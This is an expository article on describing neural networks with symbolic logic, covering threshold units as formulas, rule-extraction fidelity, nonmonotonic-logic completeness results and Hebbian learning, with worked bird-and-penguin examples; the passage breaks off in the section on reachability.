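# Explaining what neural networks learn with logical models

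## Networks, learning rules and the logics used to describe them

A logical model of a neural network describes, in symbolic logic, what the network computes or how training changed it. The network stores what it has learned as numbers, often millions of them, and a person can learn almost nothing about its behaviour by reading them. A formula such as "refuse the loan if income is low and debt is high" is easier to understand, and a person can check it against a lending policy. Researchers in computer science, logic and philosophy have tried for decades to derive such formulas from the numbers.

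*Logic and Neural Networks*, a seminar report by Belle, Benedikt and colleagues (2025), lists two uses of logic with neural networks besides explanation: stating safety properties that a network should satisfy, and supplementing scarce training examples with rules. An older approach is to write rules into a network before training. *Neural-Symbolic Computing*, by d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues (2019), describes an early system, KBANN, that turned rules such as "A if B and C" into starting weights and let users read revised rules back out after training. Explanation is harder when a network starts from random weights, because no rules were written into it.

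### Neurons, weights and training

A neural network consists of neurons, which each hold a number, and weighted connections between them. To update a neuron, the computer multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. Most networks have an input layer that holds the data (one neuron per pixel of an image, for instance), one or more hidden layers that transform it, and an output layer that holds the answer. In a feedforward network, values travel in one direction only. A recurrent network has connections that loop back, so it may need several rounds of updates to settle. A network's state consists of the values of all its neurons at a given moment. If each neuron can only be active (1) or inactive (0), the set of active neurons determines the state, so one can treat the state as that set.

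A neural network learns by changing its weights. The usual method, gradient training, uses training data, which consists of inputs paired with their correct answers. The algorithm runs some of the inputs through the network and measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers. It then calculates how a slight change to each weight would affect this error, and moves all the weights a small step to reduce it. It repeats this many thousands of times. Afterwards, the developers measure performance on test data, which they kept out of training. Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, uses no correct answers and strengthens the connection between two neurons when both are active at the same time.

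Training data rarely determine how a network will answer other inputs. With n yes-or-no inputs there are 2^n possible cases and 2^(2^n) functions that assign each case a yes or no. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) sets out this count, then studies how networks trained on some of the cases answer the rest. Three inputs give 8 cases and 256 functions. If the training data cover six of the eight cases, four of the functions fit them perfectly. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) point out that logic alone gives no reason to prefer one candidate function over another; the preference comes from an assumption, outside logic, that similar inputs have similar answers. Training still produces one of the four, and finding out which requires examining the network, since all four fit the data equally well.

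### Atoms, connectives and two kinds of "if"

The smallest statement in a formula is an atom. It is true or false of an input ("income is low") or of a neuron's activity ("neuron 7 is active"). Larger formulas combine atoms using three connectives. A AND B is true when both parts are true, A OR B is true when at least one is, and NOT A is true when A is false. The truth values of the atoms determine the truth value of the whole formula.

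Any function from binary inputs to a binary output has a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an OR of ANDs of atoms and negated atoms. One can construct it by writing each combination of inputs for which the output is 1 as an AND, then joining the ANDs with OR. The resulting formula is often longer than necessary, and merging terms can shorten it.

Logicians use "if" in two ways. A strict implication, "if A then B", is false only when A is true and B is false, so it allows no exceptions. It also still holds when information is added, so if A implies B, then A AND C implies B for any C. A looser conditional means "if A, then typically B". For example, "birds typically fly" remains acceptable although penguins do not fly, and someone who learns that a particular bird is a penguin withdraws the conclusion that it flies.

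Penalty logic, one of the formal systems that d'Avila Garcez and Odense review, behaves this way. Each sentence has a weight, which is the penalty for any case that violates it, and the cases with the lowest total penalty determine the conclusions. Suppose "birds fly" has weight 1, "penguins do not fly" weight 2 and "penguins are birds" weight 5. For an unspecified bird, the case with the lowest penalty is a flying bird that is not a penguin, with a penalty of 0. For a penguin, the penalty is 2 if it is a flying bird and 1 if it is a flightless bird, so the conclusion changes to "it does not fly". This logic matches a class of recurrent networks exactly. A Hopfield network settles into states of low "energy", and the energy of a state corresponds to the penalty. D'Avila Garcez and Odense cite a proof that every set of weighted sentences corresponds to such an energy function and vice versa.

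### One neuron as a formula

The link between neurons and formulas is easiest to see in a threshold unit, a neuron that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value and 0 otherwise. Take three inputs A, B and C, each either 0 or 1, with a weight of 1 on each connection and a threshold of 2. The sum is simply the number of active inputs, so the neuron outputs 1 when at least two of the three are active. Four of the eight input combinations qualify, and the recipe for a DNF gives:

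(A AND B AND C) OR (A AND B AND NOT C) OR (A AND NOT B AND C) OR (NOT A AND B AND C)

After merging terms, this becomes:

(A AND B) OR (A AND C) OR (B AND C)

Other weights and thresholds give other formulas.

| Weights on A, B, C | Threshold | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | A OR B OR C |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | (A AND B) OR (A AND C) OR (B AND C) |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | A AND B AND C |
| 2, 1, 1 | 2 | A OR (B AND C) |
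| 1, 1, −2 | 1 | (A AND NOT C) OR (B AND NOT C) |

The translation is exact, but it does not always help a reader. A threshold unit that turns on when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are on takes a few words to describe in English, but its shortest DNF has 184,756 ANDs, one for each way of choosing 10 of the 20 inputs.

A single threshold unit cannot compute every function. The standard example is XOR, "A or B but not both". The output must be 0 when both inputs are 0, so the threshold must be above zero. Each input alone must reach the threshold, so the two together also reach it, and the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. A network with two layers can compute XOR. More generally, *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that one can efficiently convert any Boolean circuit, meaning any arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates, into an equivalent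 network.

The idea is older than computers that could run it. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts worked it out for nerve cells, and their paper, McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, is the usual starting point for the history of artificial neural networks. They made five assumptions:

- A neuron either fires or does not.
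- It fires when a fixed number of its synapses receive excitation within a short period, whatever happened earlier and wherever on the neuron they sit.
- The only delay that matters is the one at the synapse.
- A single active inhibitory synapse blocks firing completely.
- The structure of the net does not change with time.

From these they derived a formula for any neuron that receives input from others. The neuron fires at time t if and only if none of its inhibitory inputs fired at t − 1 and, for at least one sufficiently large group of its excitatory inputs, every member fired at t − 1. The condition on excitatory inputs is an OR of ANDs. In their convention the sum must exceed the threshold, so "at least two of three" requires a threshold of 1. If the net has no loops, one can replace each atom that refers to an inner neuron with that neuron's formula, and repeat until the formula refers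 only to the net's inputs.

McCulloch and Pitts used the example of an illusion in which a cold object feels warm if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if the contact lasts longer. They wrote the sensation of heat at time t as "the heat receptor fired at t − 1, or the cold receptor fired at t − 3 and did not fire at t − 2", and then built a small net that computes this formula. They proved that one can build such a net for every formula of this type that is false when all its atoms are false. They needed this restriction because their neurons could not fire without input. Artificial networks do not need it because their thresholds can be zero or negative.

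The threshold units in these nets can output only 0 or 1, so a tiny change in a weight almost never alters the output, and the gradient provides no information about how to adjust the weights. Present-day networks trained with gradients use neurons with graded outputs instead. However, reading such a neuron as an atom or a formula requires choosing a cut-off above which it counts as active, and this choice can affect the result.

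### What a logical model can claim

Calling a formula a logical model of a network could mean that the two give the same outputs. It could also mean that the parts of the formula correspond to parts of the network, which produce those outputs in the way the formula describes. Or it could mean that a sequence of formulas, or a logical operation on them, describes how training changed the network. These claims need different evidence, and evidence for one can be worthless for another.

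A claim about outputs is the easiest to test, and testing it doesn't require looking inside the network. For a network with three yes-or-no inputs, running all eight cases is enough. Larger networks soon have too many cases to run, so researchers must either prove equivalence mathematically or compare outputs on a sample of inputs.

Matching a network's outputs is not enough to show that a formula describes its parts. XOR is again an example, since it can be written as (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), or as (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A). One network might have a hidden neuron for "A OR B" and another for "A AND B", with the second inhibiting the output. A different network might have a hidden neuron for each half of the other formula. The two networks agree on all four inputs, but intervening on a hidden neuron can distinguish them. When both inputs are 1, forcing the "A AND B" neuron to 0 changes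 the first network's output from 0 to 1. In the second network, both hidden neurons are already at 0, so forcing either of them to 0 changes nothing.

It is unclear how much such tests can settle. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR with only two hidden layers of three neurons, which made it small enough to search exhaustively. They first deleted everything outside a chosen subset of neurons and connections and checked whether the remainder still computed XOR. It did for 85 subsets, each of which allowed on average about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates. They then took two candidate algorithms for XOR, assigned the steps of each to groups of neurons, and tested whether changing a step had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with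 a total of 159 different assignments of steps to neurons.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of gate readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. These are toy networks with two inputs, and Méloux and colleagues leave open how far the finding applies to large ones, though they also found 3,209 working subsets in the final layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Some interventions do eliminate readings, as the XOR example shows, so a claim about a network's parts is weak if no intervention has tested it. But many other readings might pass the same test, so it would be a mistake to present one that passes as the only one.

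The mapping between neurons and atoms also cannot be arbitrary. d'Avila Garcez and Odense show that if it were, even a network that always settles into the same state could "encode" any theory in any logic, because that state could be declared to stand for exactly the situations in which the theory is true. Someone who claims that a neuron represents low income therefore needs a reason for that assignment other than that it produces the right formula.

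The calculus of McCulloch and Pitts assumes a net that does not change. To deal with learning, they replaced the changing net with a fictitious one that has fixed connections and behaves in the same way, but they cautioned that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They took learning to be a lasting physical change, which the calculus did not describe.

The two-of-three neuron shows why comparing formulas before and after training is not enough to explain how a network learned. Suppose the threshold stays at 2 and training raises all three weights from 1 to 2. If the weights rise together, the formula stays at "at least two of three" until they reach 2, then jumps to A OR B OR C. If they rise one after another, the formula changes to A OR (B AND C), then A OR B, and finally A OR B OR C. In both cases, the weights also change for long stretches while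 the formula stays the same. A claim about training therefore needs measurements at many points during training, or a proof that each application of the learning rule amounts to a particular logical operation. Such proofs exist for a simple form of Hebbian learning.

### Fidelity and accuracy

The standard measure of how closely a logical model matches a network is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two give the same output, whether or not that output is correct. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which an output is correct. The distinction comes from work on rule extraction, which derives readable rules from a trained network. Craven and Shavlik judged their decision trees by fidelity to the network in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*.

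If a network decides 100 loan applications and gets 90 right, a set of rules that reproduces all its decisions, including the mistakes, has 100 percent fidelity to the network and 90 percent accuracy. Another set that decides every application correctly has 100 percent accuracy but only 90 percent fidelity. The second set would be better for deciding loans but worse for explaining the network, because it does not account for the ten mistakes, which an auditor probably most wants to understand.

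The complete rule lists in *NN2Rules* (2022) agree with the network on every input by construction, so they have the same accuracy on test data as the network. But equal accuracy does not imply perfect fidelity. Two systems that are each right on 90 of 100 cases may make the same ten mistakes, or they may make different ones and disagree on as many as 20 cases, so fidelity can range from 80 to 100 percent.

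Researchers still infer high fidelity from high accuracy. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which describes a rule-extraction system, does so for networks with an accuracy of just over 95 percent and extracted rules that reached 94 percent at best. If the networks' accuracy is rounded to 95 percent, the networks and the best rules could disagree on anywhere from 1 to 11 percent of the inputs. The fidelity may well be high, but the accuracies do not establish it.

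Where a network makes mistakes, no set of rules can match both the network and the truth. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and proposed aiming for accuracy when the network is only a means of finding good rules, and for fidelity when the goal is to understand the network. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* (2020) endorses this division and adds that accuracy is a misleading measure in the second case, since the network itself will stay in use. That seems right, and it means that an extracted rule that outperforms its network fails to describe the network in the cases where they differ.

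The literature does not use these terms consistently. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), a systematic review, defines fidelity as agreement with the network's predictions and distinguishes it from completeness, the share of inputs that the rules cover. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025), however, introduces new names for related properties because other authors often use "fidelity" and "completeness" for agreement with the training data. Agreement with the training data does not establish agreement with a particular network, because networks that behave differently can fit the same data, as the four candidate functions showed.

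A fidelity score also depends on which inputs are tested. A network with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 1,048,576 possible input combinations, and a test on 10,000 of them covers less than 1 percent. If the tested combinations resemble the training data, a formula can agree with the network on nearly all of them and still disagree with it on unusual ones, where a user may most need an explanation.

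## Proofs that a trained network reasons by a logic of typical cases

A mathematical proof can cover every input and every network of a given kind, while a fidelity score covers only the inputs that someone has tried. One group of proofs shows that activity spreads through a network according to the laws of a logic whose conditionals have the form "if A, then typically B". They apply to any network of the right kind with fixed weights, whether those weights were learned in training or set by a human designer.

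### Formulas as states

McCulloch and Pitts assigned one atom to each neuron. In *Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks*, Balkenius and Gärdenfors (1991) instead let a formula denote a state of the network. "This is a bird" might correspond to fifty active neurons, none of which means "bird" by itself. The formula is true of the network whenever all fifty are active, regardless of the other neurons, so a state with more active neurons carries more information. If the state for "penguin" consists of the fifty bird neurons and ten more, every state that represents a penguin also represents a bird.

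Combining formulas then means combining sets of neurons. The state for A AND B is the union of the two sets. This suits neurons that detect features, even though "and" usually narrows things down. If one neuron detects red objects and another detects large ones, a large red object activates both. The state for A OR B is the set of neurons that A and B have in common.

Balkenius and Gärdenfors test the conditional "If A, then typically B", written A ⇒ B, by switching on the neurons of A, holding them on, and letting activity spread until the network settles. The conditional holds if the final state includes all the neurons of B. They hold the input on because some networks would otherwise switch part of it off again.

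Some laws, such as A ⇒ A, follow directly from this definition. Cumulativity is less obvious. It requires that adding a conclusion to the premises leaves everything else that follows unchanged, and Balkenius and Gärdenfors found a network of four neurons that violates it. Its connections run both ways, with weights of +1 between neurons 1 and 2, +2 between 1 and 4, +3 between 3 and 4, and −10 between 2 and 3. Activity starting at neuron 1 reaches neurons 2 and 4 first, and neuron 2 then keeps neuron 3 off. Activity starting at neuron 4 reaches neurons 1 and 3 first, and neuron 3 then keeps neuron 2 off. Neurons 1 and 4 therefore activate each other but lead to different final states, whereas cumulativity would require each to lead to the same state as both together.

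They then changed how the neurons combine their inputs, so that excitation has less effect on a neuron that is already very active and inhibition has less effect on one that is nearly silent. The same four neurons now settled into the same state from either starting point. Extensive simulations suggested that cumulativity holds for all networks of this second kind, but Balkenius and Gärdenfors did not prove it.

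### Propagation in a small network

In a feedforward network of threshold units, the order in which neurons switch on cannot affect the result, because activity never returns to a neuron it has passed. For any set S of neurons, including hidden ones, Prop(S) is the set of neurons that end up active when S is held on. It can be computed by going through the remaining neurons in order from the input side and switching on each one whose weighted sum reaches its threshold. A ⇒ B holds if applying Prop to the state of A gives a set that contains the state of B.

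In *Reduction Axioms for Iterated Hebbian Learning*, Kisby, Blanco and Moss illustrate this with three requirements: penguins are birds without exception, birds typically fly, and "penguins typically fly" does not hold. A network with four neurons can meet them. Every threshold is 1, and the weights are as follows.

| From | Weight to "bird" | Weight to "flies" |
|---|---|---|
| eagle | 1 | 0 |
| penguin | 1 | −3 |
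| bird | none | 1 |

Five starting states show how it behaves.

| Switched on | Sum at "bird" | Sum at "flies" | Prop |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | held on | 1 | bird, flies |
| eagle | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | eagle, bird, flies |
| penguin | 1 | −3 + 1 = −2 | penguin, bird |
| bird, penguin | held on | 1 − 3 = −2 | bird, penguin |
| eagle, penguin | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 − 3 + 1 = −2 | eagle, penguin, bird |

The first row gives bird ⇒ flies. Adding "penguin" to the starting state removes "flies" from the result. Conditionals also can't always be chained, since penguin ⇒ bird and bird ⇒ flies both hold but penguin ⇒ flies does not. The step from "penguin" to "bird" has no exceptions, because no negative weight leads to "bird" and so no additional input can remove it.

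The "flies" neuron is inactive, so the table establishes only that penguin ⇒ flies fails. Concluding that penguins typically do not fly would require a state for "does not fly", and nobody has yet chosen one.

### Four laws of propagation

Prop obeys four laws in every feedforward network of threshold units:

- **Inclusion:** Prop(S) contains S.
- **Idempotence:** Prop(Prop(S)) = Prop(S), so propagating a second time adds nothing.
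- **Cumulativity:** if T contains S and Prop(S) contains T, then Prop(T) = Prop(S).
- **Loop:** if Prop(S₀) contains S₁, Prop(S₁) contains S₂, and so on until Prop(Sₖ) contains S₀, then all these sets have the same Prop.

The first two follow almost directly from the definition. The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb proved the other two for networks without cycles. *Nonmonotonic reasoning by inhibition nets* (Leitgeb, 2001) builds a completeness theorem on these results.

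To prove cumulativity, suppose T lies between S and Prop(S), and consider the state Prop(S) with T held on instead of S. Every neuron of T is active in this state. Every other active neuron has a weighted sum that reaches its threshold, and every inactive neuron has a sum below its threshold. No neuron changes, so the network can rest in this state with T held on. A feedforward network has only one resting state for each input, so Prop(S) must equal Prop(T).

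The loop law is proved by comparing the final states layer by layer. A neuron in the first layer is active only if someone switched it on. Each set in the chain therefore contains the first-layer neurons of the next set, and because the chain returns to its start, all the sets have the same first-layer neurons. The second-layer neurons then receive the same sums in every case. Those that reach their threshold are active in all the final states, and the argument around the chain applies again to the rest. The same reasoning covers each later layer.

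This proof requires wiring without cycles. The loop law fails, for example, in a ring of three threshold units a, b and c, each with threshold 1, where each unit excites the next with weight 1 and inhibits the previous one with weight −1. Holding a on turns b on, but c stays off because it receives 1 from b and −1 from a. So a ⇒ b holds and a ⇒ c does not. By symmetry, b ⇒ c and c ⇒ a also hold, and from these three the loop law would wrongly derive a ⇒ c.

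The list does not include monotonicity, the law that a larger starting state always gives a larger result. The penguin example violates this law, but the law holds in networks without inhibition, where no neuron can switch another off.

### Leitgeb's completeness theorem

The laws of Prop correspond to rules for conditionals that Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor had studied in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (1990). One of their systems, called CL, consists of these rules:

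- A ⇒ A.
- Strictly equivalent premises have the same typical consequences.
- If A ⇒ B, and B strictly implies C, then A ⇒ C.
- If A ⇒ B and (A AND B) ⇒ C, then A ⇒ C.
- If A ⇒ B and A ⇒ C, then (A AND B) ⇒ C.
- If a chain of conditionals leads from A₀ back to A₀, any formula in the chain typically implies any other.

The fourth and fifth rules together express cumulativity. In the small network, penguin ⇒ bird holds, so "penguin" and "penguin AND bird" must have the same consequences, and they do in the third and fourth rows of the second table.

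Leitgeb's theorem concerns inhibition nets, which have no weights and whose inhibitory connections block other connections instead of acting on neurons. He also showed that a network with binary outputs and fixed weights behaves like some inhibition net, which extends the result to layered networks of threshold units. Soundness, the first half of the theorem, means that the conditionals true of any such network obey all the rules of CL, provided that the assignment of states to formulas meets a few conditions, such as using unions for AND. Completeness, the converse, means that for any consistent set of conditionals closed under the rules, exactly those conditionals are true of some such network.

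Completeness shows that the networks share no further law that CL omits, which soundness alone would leave open. Any pattern of inference that CL does not support fails in at least one network. One such pattern is the rule called Or: if A ⇒ C and B ⇒ C, then (A OR B) ⇒ C. Balkenius and Gärdenfors had already described a network in which it fails. Neurons 1 and 3 each excite neuron 4 with weight 2, neuron 2 inhibits it with weight −1, and its threshold is 1. If A is the state {1, 2} and B is {2, 3}, each activates neuron 4 with a sum of 1. A OR B is represented by their overlap, {2}, which only inhibits neuron 4.

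The completeness proof constructs the required network from a list of possible situations, ordered from more to less normal. Each situation has a neuron, which is active when the situation is excluded. For example, the list could contain a flying bird that is not a penguin and, less normal, a flightless penguin. A neuron that is always on excites the second situation's neuron, but the first situation's neuron blocks this connection when active. The input "bird" excludes neither situation, so the first neuron stays off and the second switches on. Only the flying bird is left, and the conclusion is "flies". The input "penguin" excludes the flying bird, so the first neuron is active and blocks the excitation of the second, leaving the flightless penguin. In general, the neurons that stay inactive are those of the most normal situations in which the premise is true.

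A network built in this way looks nothing like one whose neurons detect wings or beaks. The theorem guarantees that some network realises a given set of conditionals, but it gives no reason to expect that training would find that network or produce one with a similar structure.

In a sequel published in 2003, *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II*, Leitgeb matched other kinds of wiring with other logics.

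| Network | Logic it matches exactly |
|---|---|
| Cycles allowed, if every input that represents a formula leads to a single resting state | CL without the loop rule |
| No cycles | CL |
| No cycles, and activity in the neurons that carry meaning never switches on another of them | CL with the Or rule |
| As in the first row, but without inhibition | CL without the loop rule, but with monotonicity |

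The condition in the third row is strict, and the eagle and penguin network violates it because "penguin" switches on "bird". The third row also requires particular states for NOT and OR. Leitgeb acknowledges that he adopted these mainly to obtain the theorem and that they are less clearly motivated than his treatment of AND.

### Graded activations

Networks trained with gradients have graded outputs, so a logic for them needs degrees of truth. In *Temporal Many-valued Conditional Logics*, Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2024) give each atom a value between 0 and 1 in each possible situation. A typicality operator T picks out the most typical cases, so T(bird) means "a typical bird". Each formula has its own ordering of situations by typicality, so something can be a typical swimmer but an untypical bird. In the stricter of their two versions, one situation is more typical for a formula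 A than another exactly when A has a higher value in the first.

We can apply this to a network by treating each input as a situation and each labelled neuron's activation as a degree of truth. Suppose a network responds to three pictures as follows.

| Picture | "bird" | "flies" |
|---|---|---|
| sparrow | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| gull | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| penguin | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The sparrow and the gull are the typical birds because they have the highest value for "bird". Alviano and colleagues give an implication degree 1 in a situation if its conclusion has at least as high a value as its premise, and otherwise the value of its conclusion. The degree is therefore 1 for the sparrow and 0.8 for the gull, and "typical birds fly" takes the lower of the two, 0.8. The strict implication "birds fly" also covers the penguin, so its degree is only 0.1.

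Prop determines which neurons a given state goes on to activate, whereas the graded conditional compares activations across inputs, regardless of how they arise. The conditional also depends heavily on the highest-scoring input. If a fourth picture, of a weathervane, scores 0.95 for "bird" and 0.2 for "flies", it becomes the only typical bird, and the degree of the conditional drops from 0.8 to 0.2. Alviano and colleagues also allow a finite scale of truth values. On a coarse scale, more inputs tie for most typical, so a single input is less likely to displace all the others.

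They prove that the standard rules for conditionals, this time including Or, hold for conclusions of degree 1 drawn from a set of graded statements. The proof assumes that A AND B takes the lower of the values of A and B, and that A OR B takes the higher. Some rules may fail under other choices. The proof does not cover conclusions of lower degree, such as the 0.8 in the example. The logic also has time operators, so it can express statements such as "young people who live in town normally get a loan eventually, with degree at least 0.8".

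### When a network encodes a logic

These results use different networks, logics and ways of assigning meaning. d'Avila Garcez and Odense propose a general definition of what it means for a network to encode a set of sentences L, with three ingredients:

1. An encoding map assigns to each state a set of interpretations, where an interpretation makes every atom either true or false.
2. The stable states are those in which the network ends up. For a feedforward network, these are its pairs of inputs and outputs.
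3. An aggregation function, often union or intersection, combines the interpretations of all the stable states into one set, M(N).

Let M(L) be the set of interpretations in which every sentence of L is true. The network is a "neural model" of L if M(N) is not empty and lies within M(L). It is a "semantic encoding" of L if, in addition, the statements true throughout M(N) are exactly those that follow from L. D'Avila Garcez and Odense usually replace this last condition with the simpler one that M(N) equals M(L). A class of networks is equivalent to a logic if every network in the class encodes some set of the logic's sentences and every set of the logic's sentences is encoded by some network in the class.

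*A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022), an earlier version of this work, describes a network that is a neural model of three sentences but not a semantic encoding of them. The network has neurons A, B and C and one hidden neuron. A constant input keeps A on, another keeps B off, and the hidden neuron passes activity from A or B to C. Started with only B and C active, the network settles after two updates with A and C active and B inactive. The three sentences are "A", "if A then C" and "if B then C". Two interpretations satisfy them, one with B true and one with B false, and the network produces only the second. It is therefore a neural model of the sentences, but it is not a semantic encoding because it also makes B false, which does not follow from them. The network does encode the same sentences if they are read as a logic program, in which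 an atom that no rule supports is false.

The definition also gives a second logical model of the eagle and penguin network. The network's 16 possible starting states lead to 8 different final states. If each neuron is an atom, these are exactly the 8 interpretations in which three strict sentences are true: eagles are birds, penguins are birds, and birds that are not penguins fly. The third sentence makes the exception explicit. The network activates "flies" when it receives "bird" alone, but "flies" does not follow strictly from "bird", since the bird might be a penguin. The list of final states omits which starting states led to each one, and the conditionals supply that information.

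*Neural Logic Programs and Neural Nets* (Antić, 2024) gives a more literal translation. It proves that if neurons stay active once they switch on, every binary network is equivalent to a program with one rule per neuron. But the rules keep the numerical weights, so the program is hardly easier to read than the network.

### Choosing what the states mean

All these proofs assume that someone has already decided which states stand for which formulas. A threshold unit with two inputs, weights of 1 and a threshold of 2 computes AND if 1 means "true". If 0 means "true", the same unit computes OR, because its output is then true whenever at least one input is. Even researchers who agree on Prop make different choices. Kisby and colleagues represent A AND B as the overlap of two states, whereas Balkenius and Gärdenfors, and also Leitgeb, both use the union. With one neuron per concept, as in the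 eagle and penguin network, the overlap of "bird" and "penguin" is empty and activates nothing, so Kisby and colleagues' convention needs concepts that share neurons. Finding out what the neurons of an existing network respond to is a separate, empirical task.

Some conditionals also describe states that never occur in normal use. If the network receives input only through its "eagle" and "penguin" neurons, the hidden neuron "bird" is never active by itself. The conditional bird ⇒ flies then describes what would happen if someone switched on the "bird" neuron directly. This can still be informative, and testing it takes a single run of the network.

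Soundness also means that every feedforward network of threshold units, even one with random weights, obeys the rules of CL under a suitable assignment of states. We therefore can't infer anything about what a trained network learned from the fact that it obeys them. What it learned shows only in which conditionals hold, such as bird ⇒ flies, and these depend on the weights. Leitgeb leaves learning aside and treats the wiring, and therefore the conditionals, as fixed. In the small network, raising the weight from "bird" to "flies" from 1 to 4 makes penguin ⇒ flies true, since 4 − 3 = 1, but the network obeys CL both before and after the change.

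## Proofs of what Hebbian learning changes in a network's beliefs

Leitgeb's logic cannot express how training changes a network. Kisby and colleagues, whose three requirements about birds and penguins led to the small network above, try to express this by adding a symbol for learning to the logic. The formula [A]B is true of a network if B is true after the network is trained on A. A law about [A] then covers every training run of a certain kind. In this literature, saying that a network "believes" that birds typically fly means only that bird ⇒ flies holds in it.

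The training method is Hebbian learning, which is so much simpler than gradient training that one can calculate its effect on every weight by hand.

### A single update

To update a network on A, we first activate the neurons in A and let activity spread, which gives Prop(A). We then add a fixed learning rate η to the weight of every connection between two neurons in Prop(A) and leave all other weights unchanged. If activity did not spread first, the rule would never strengthen any connection beyond the input layer.

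In the eagle and penguin network, "eagle" activates "bird" and "flies". With a learning rate of 1, one update on "eagle" raises the weight from "eagle" to "bird" from 1 to 2, the weight from "bird" to "flies" from 1 to 2, and the weight from "eagle" to "flies" from 0 to 1. The connections from "penguin" keep their weights of 1 and −3.

An update on A never changes Prop(A), because the neurons in Prop(A) receive more excitation from one another and the connections into all other neurons stay the same. Repeated updates on A therefore strengthen the same connections.

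### The axioms of 2022

Kisby, Blanco and Moss (2022), in *The Logic of Hebbian Learning*, listed axioms for a single update and argued that they hold in every feedforward network with binary outputs. Some are simple bookkeeping. For example, learning does not change which neurons an atom stands for, and "after learning, not B" means the same as "not: after learning, B". Two axioms describe what learning does to propagation:

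- **No Surprises:** everything that B activated before training on A, it still activates afterwards.
- **Typicality Preservation:** after training on A, B activates nothing that neither A nor B activated before.

Neither holds in general, and the paper's worked example violates the first. The example is a network that classifies animals as flying or not. One input neuron is on for birds, and another is on for four black-and-white animals: penguins, orcas, zebras and pandas. Orcas, zebras and pandas also have an input neuron each. The bird input switches on a hidden neuron that excites "flies" with weight 2. A second hidden neuron inhibits "flies" with weight −2. Its incoming weights are −2 from the black-and-white input and 3 from each of the three mammal inputs. All thresholds are 1.

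At first this network wrongly classifies penguins as flying. An orca activates the second hidden neuron with a sum of −2 + 3 = 1, so an update on "orca" raises the weight from the black-and-white input to that neuron from −2 to −1. Updates on "zebra" and "panda" raise it to 0 and then 1. A penguin now activates both hidden neurons, so the sum at "flies" is 2 − 2 = 0 and the network no longer classifies penguins as flying, though birds in general still activate "flies".

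After training, "penguin" no longer activates "flies", which Kisby and colleagues present as a success because the network has corrected a mistake. But No Surprises rules out this change. The argument for the axiom was that stronger weights can only expand what a state activates. This is true in a network without inhibition, but with inhibition a stronger weight can switch on a neuron that switches another one off. The correction is also not specific to penguins, which never appear in the training data. If "magpie" activated the same two inputs, the network would stop concluding that magpies fly.

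Typicality Preservation fails even when no neuron is lost. Suppose the eagle and penguin network has a fifth neuron, "seabird in flight", which receives 0.5 from "penguin" and 0.5 from "flies" and also has a threshold of 1. Before the update, neither "eagle" nor "penguin" activates it. One update on "eagle" with a learning rate of 3 raises the "bird"-to-"flies" weight to 4, so the sum at "flies" for a penguin becomes −3 + 4 = 1. "Penguin" then activates "flies", and the two together activate "seabird in flight".

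The 2022 paper also left open whether its axioms were complete, and it gave no exact rule for what B activates after training. The same three researchers found such a rule for a different form of training, in which the updates continue until they have no further effect.

### Training until nothing more changes

Schultz Kisby, Blanco and Moss, in *What Do Hebbian Learners Learn?*, published in 2024, study this iterated update. (Schultz Kisby is the Kisby of the earlier paper.) They give a number of updates that is always enough:

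(t − |N| × m) / η, rounded up, and at least 1

Here t is the threshold, |N| is the number of neurons, η is the learning rate, and m is the lowest sum of negative weights into any one neuron. After this many updates, a single active neuron in Prop(A) can switch on any neuron in Prop(A) it connects to, even if all of that neuron's inhibitory inputs are active.

The only negative weight in the eagle and penguin network is −3, so with a learning rate of 1 the formula gives 1 − 4 × (−3) = 13 updates. Training on "eagle" affects penguins as follows.

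| Updates on "eagle" | Weight from "eagle" to "bird" | Weight from "eagle" to "flies" | Weight from "bird" to "flies" | Sum at "flies" for a penguin | penguin ⇒ flies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | no |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | no |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | no |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | yes |
| 13 | 14 | 13 | 14 | 11 | yes |

From the third update on, the network classifies penguins as flying, although it was trained only on eagles. Its propagation doesn't change after that, so 13 updates are more than enough. The factor |N| makes this number unnecessarily large. Inhibition can subtract at most 3 from the sum at any neuron here, so the same reasoning without that factor gives 4. The "fixed point" refers only to propagation, since the weights would keep growing if training continued.

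Training on eagles removes the exception for penguins from one of the three strict sentences that describe the network's final states, so "birds that are not penguins fly" becomes "birds fly". The number of possible final states falls from 8 to 6, as the two with a flightless penguin are ruled out. Kisby and colleagues give a similar example in which a network trained on puffins comes to classify penguins as flying, because the two birds share enough features.

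### The central equation

A second operation, Reach, lets one predict this result without training the network. For a set S of neurons, Reach(S) contains S and every neuron reachable from S by following connections forwards, whatever their weights, including 0. For example, Reach(bird) consists of "bird" and "flies".

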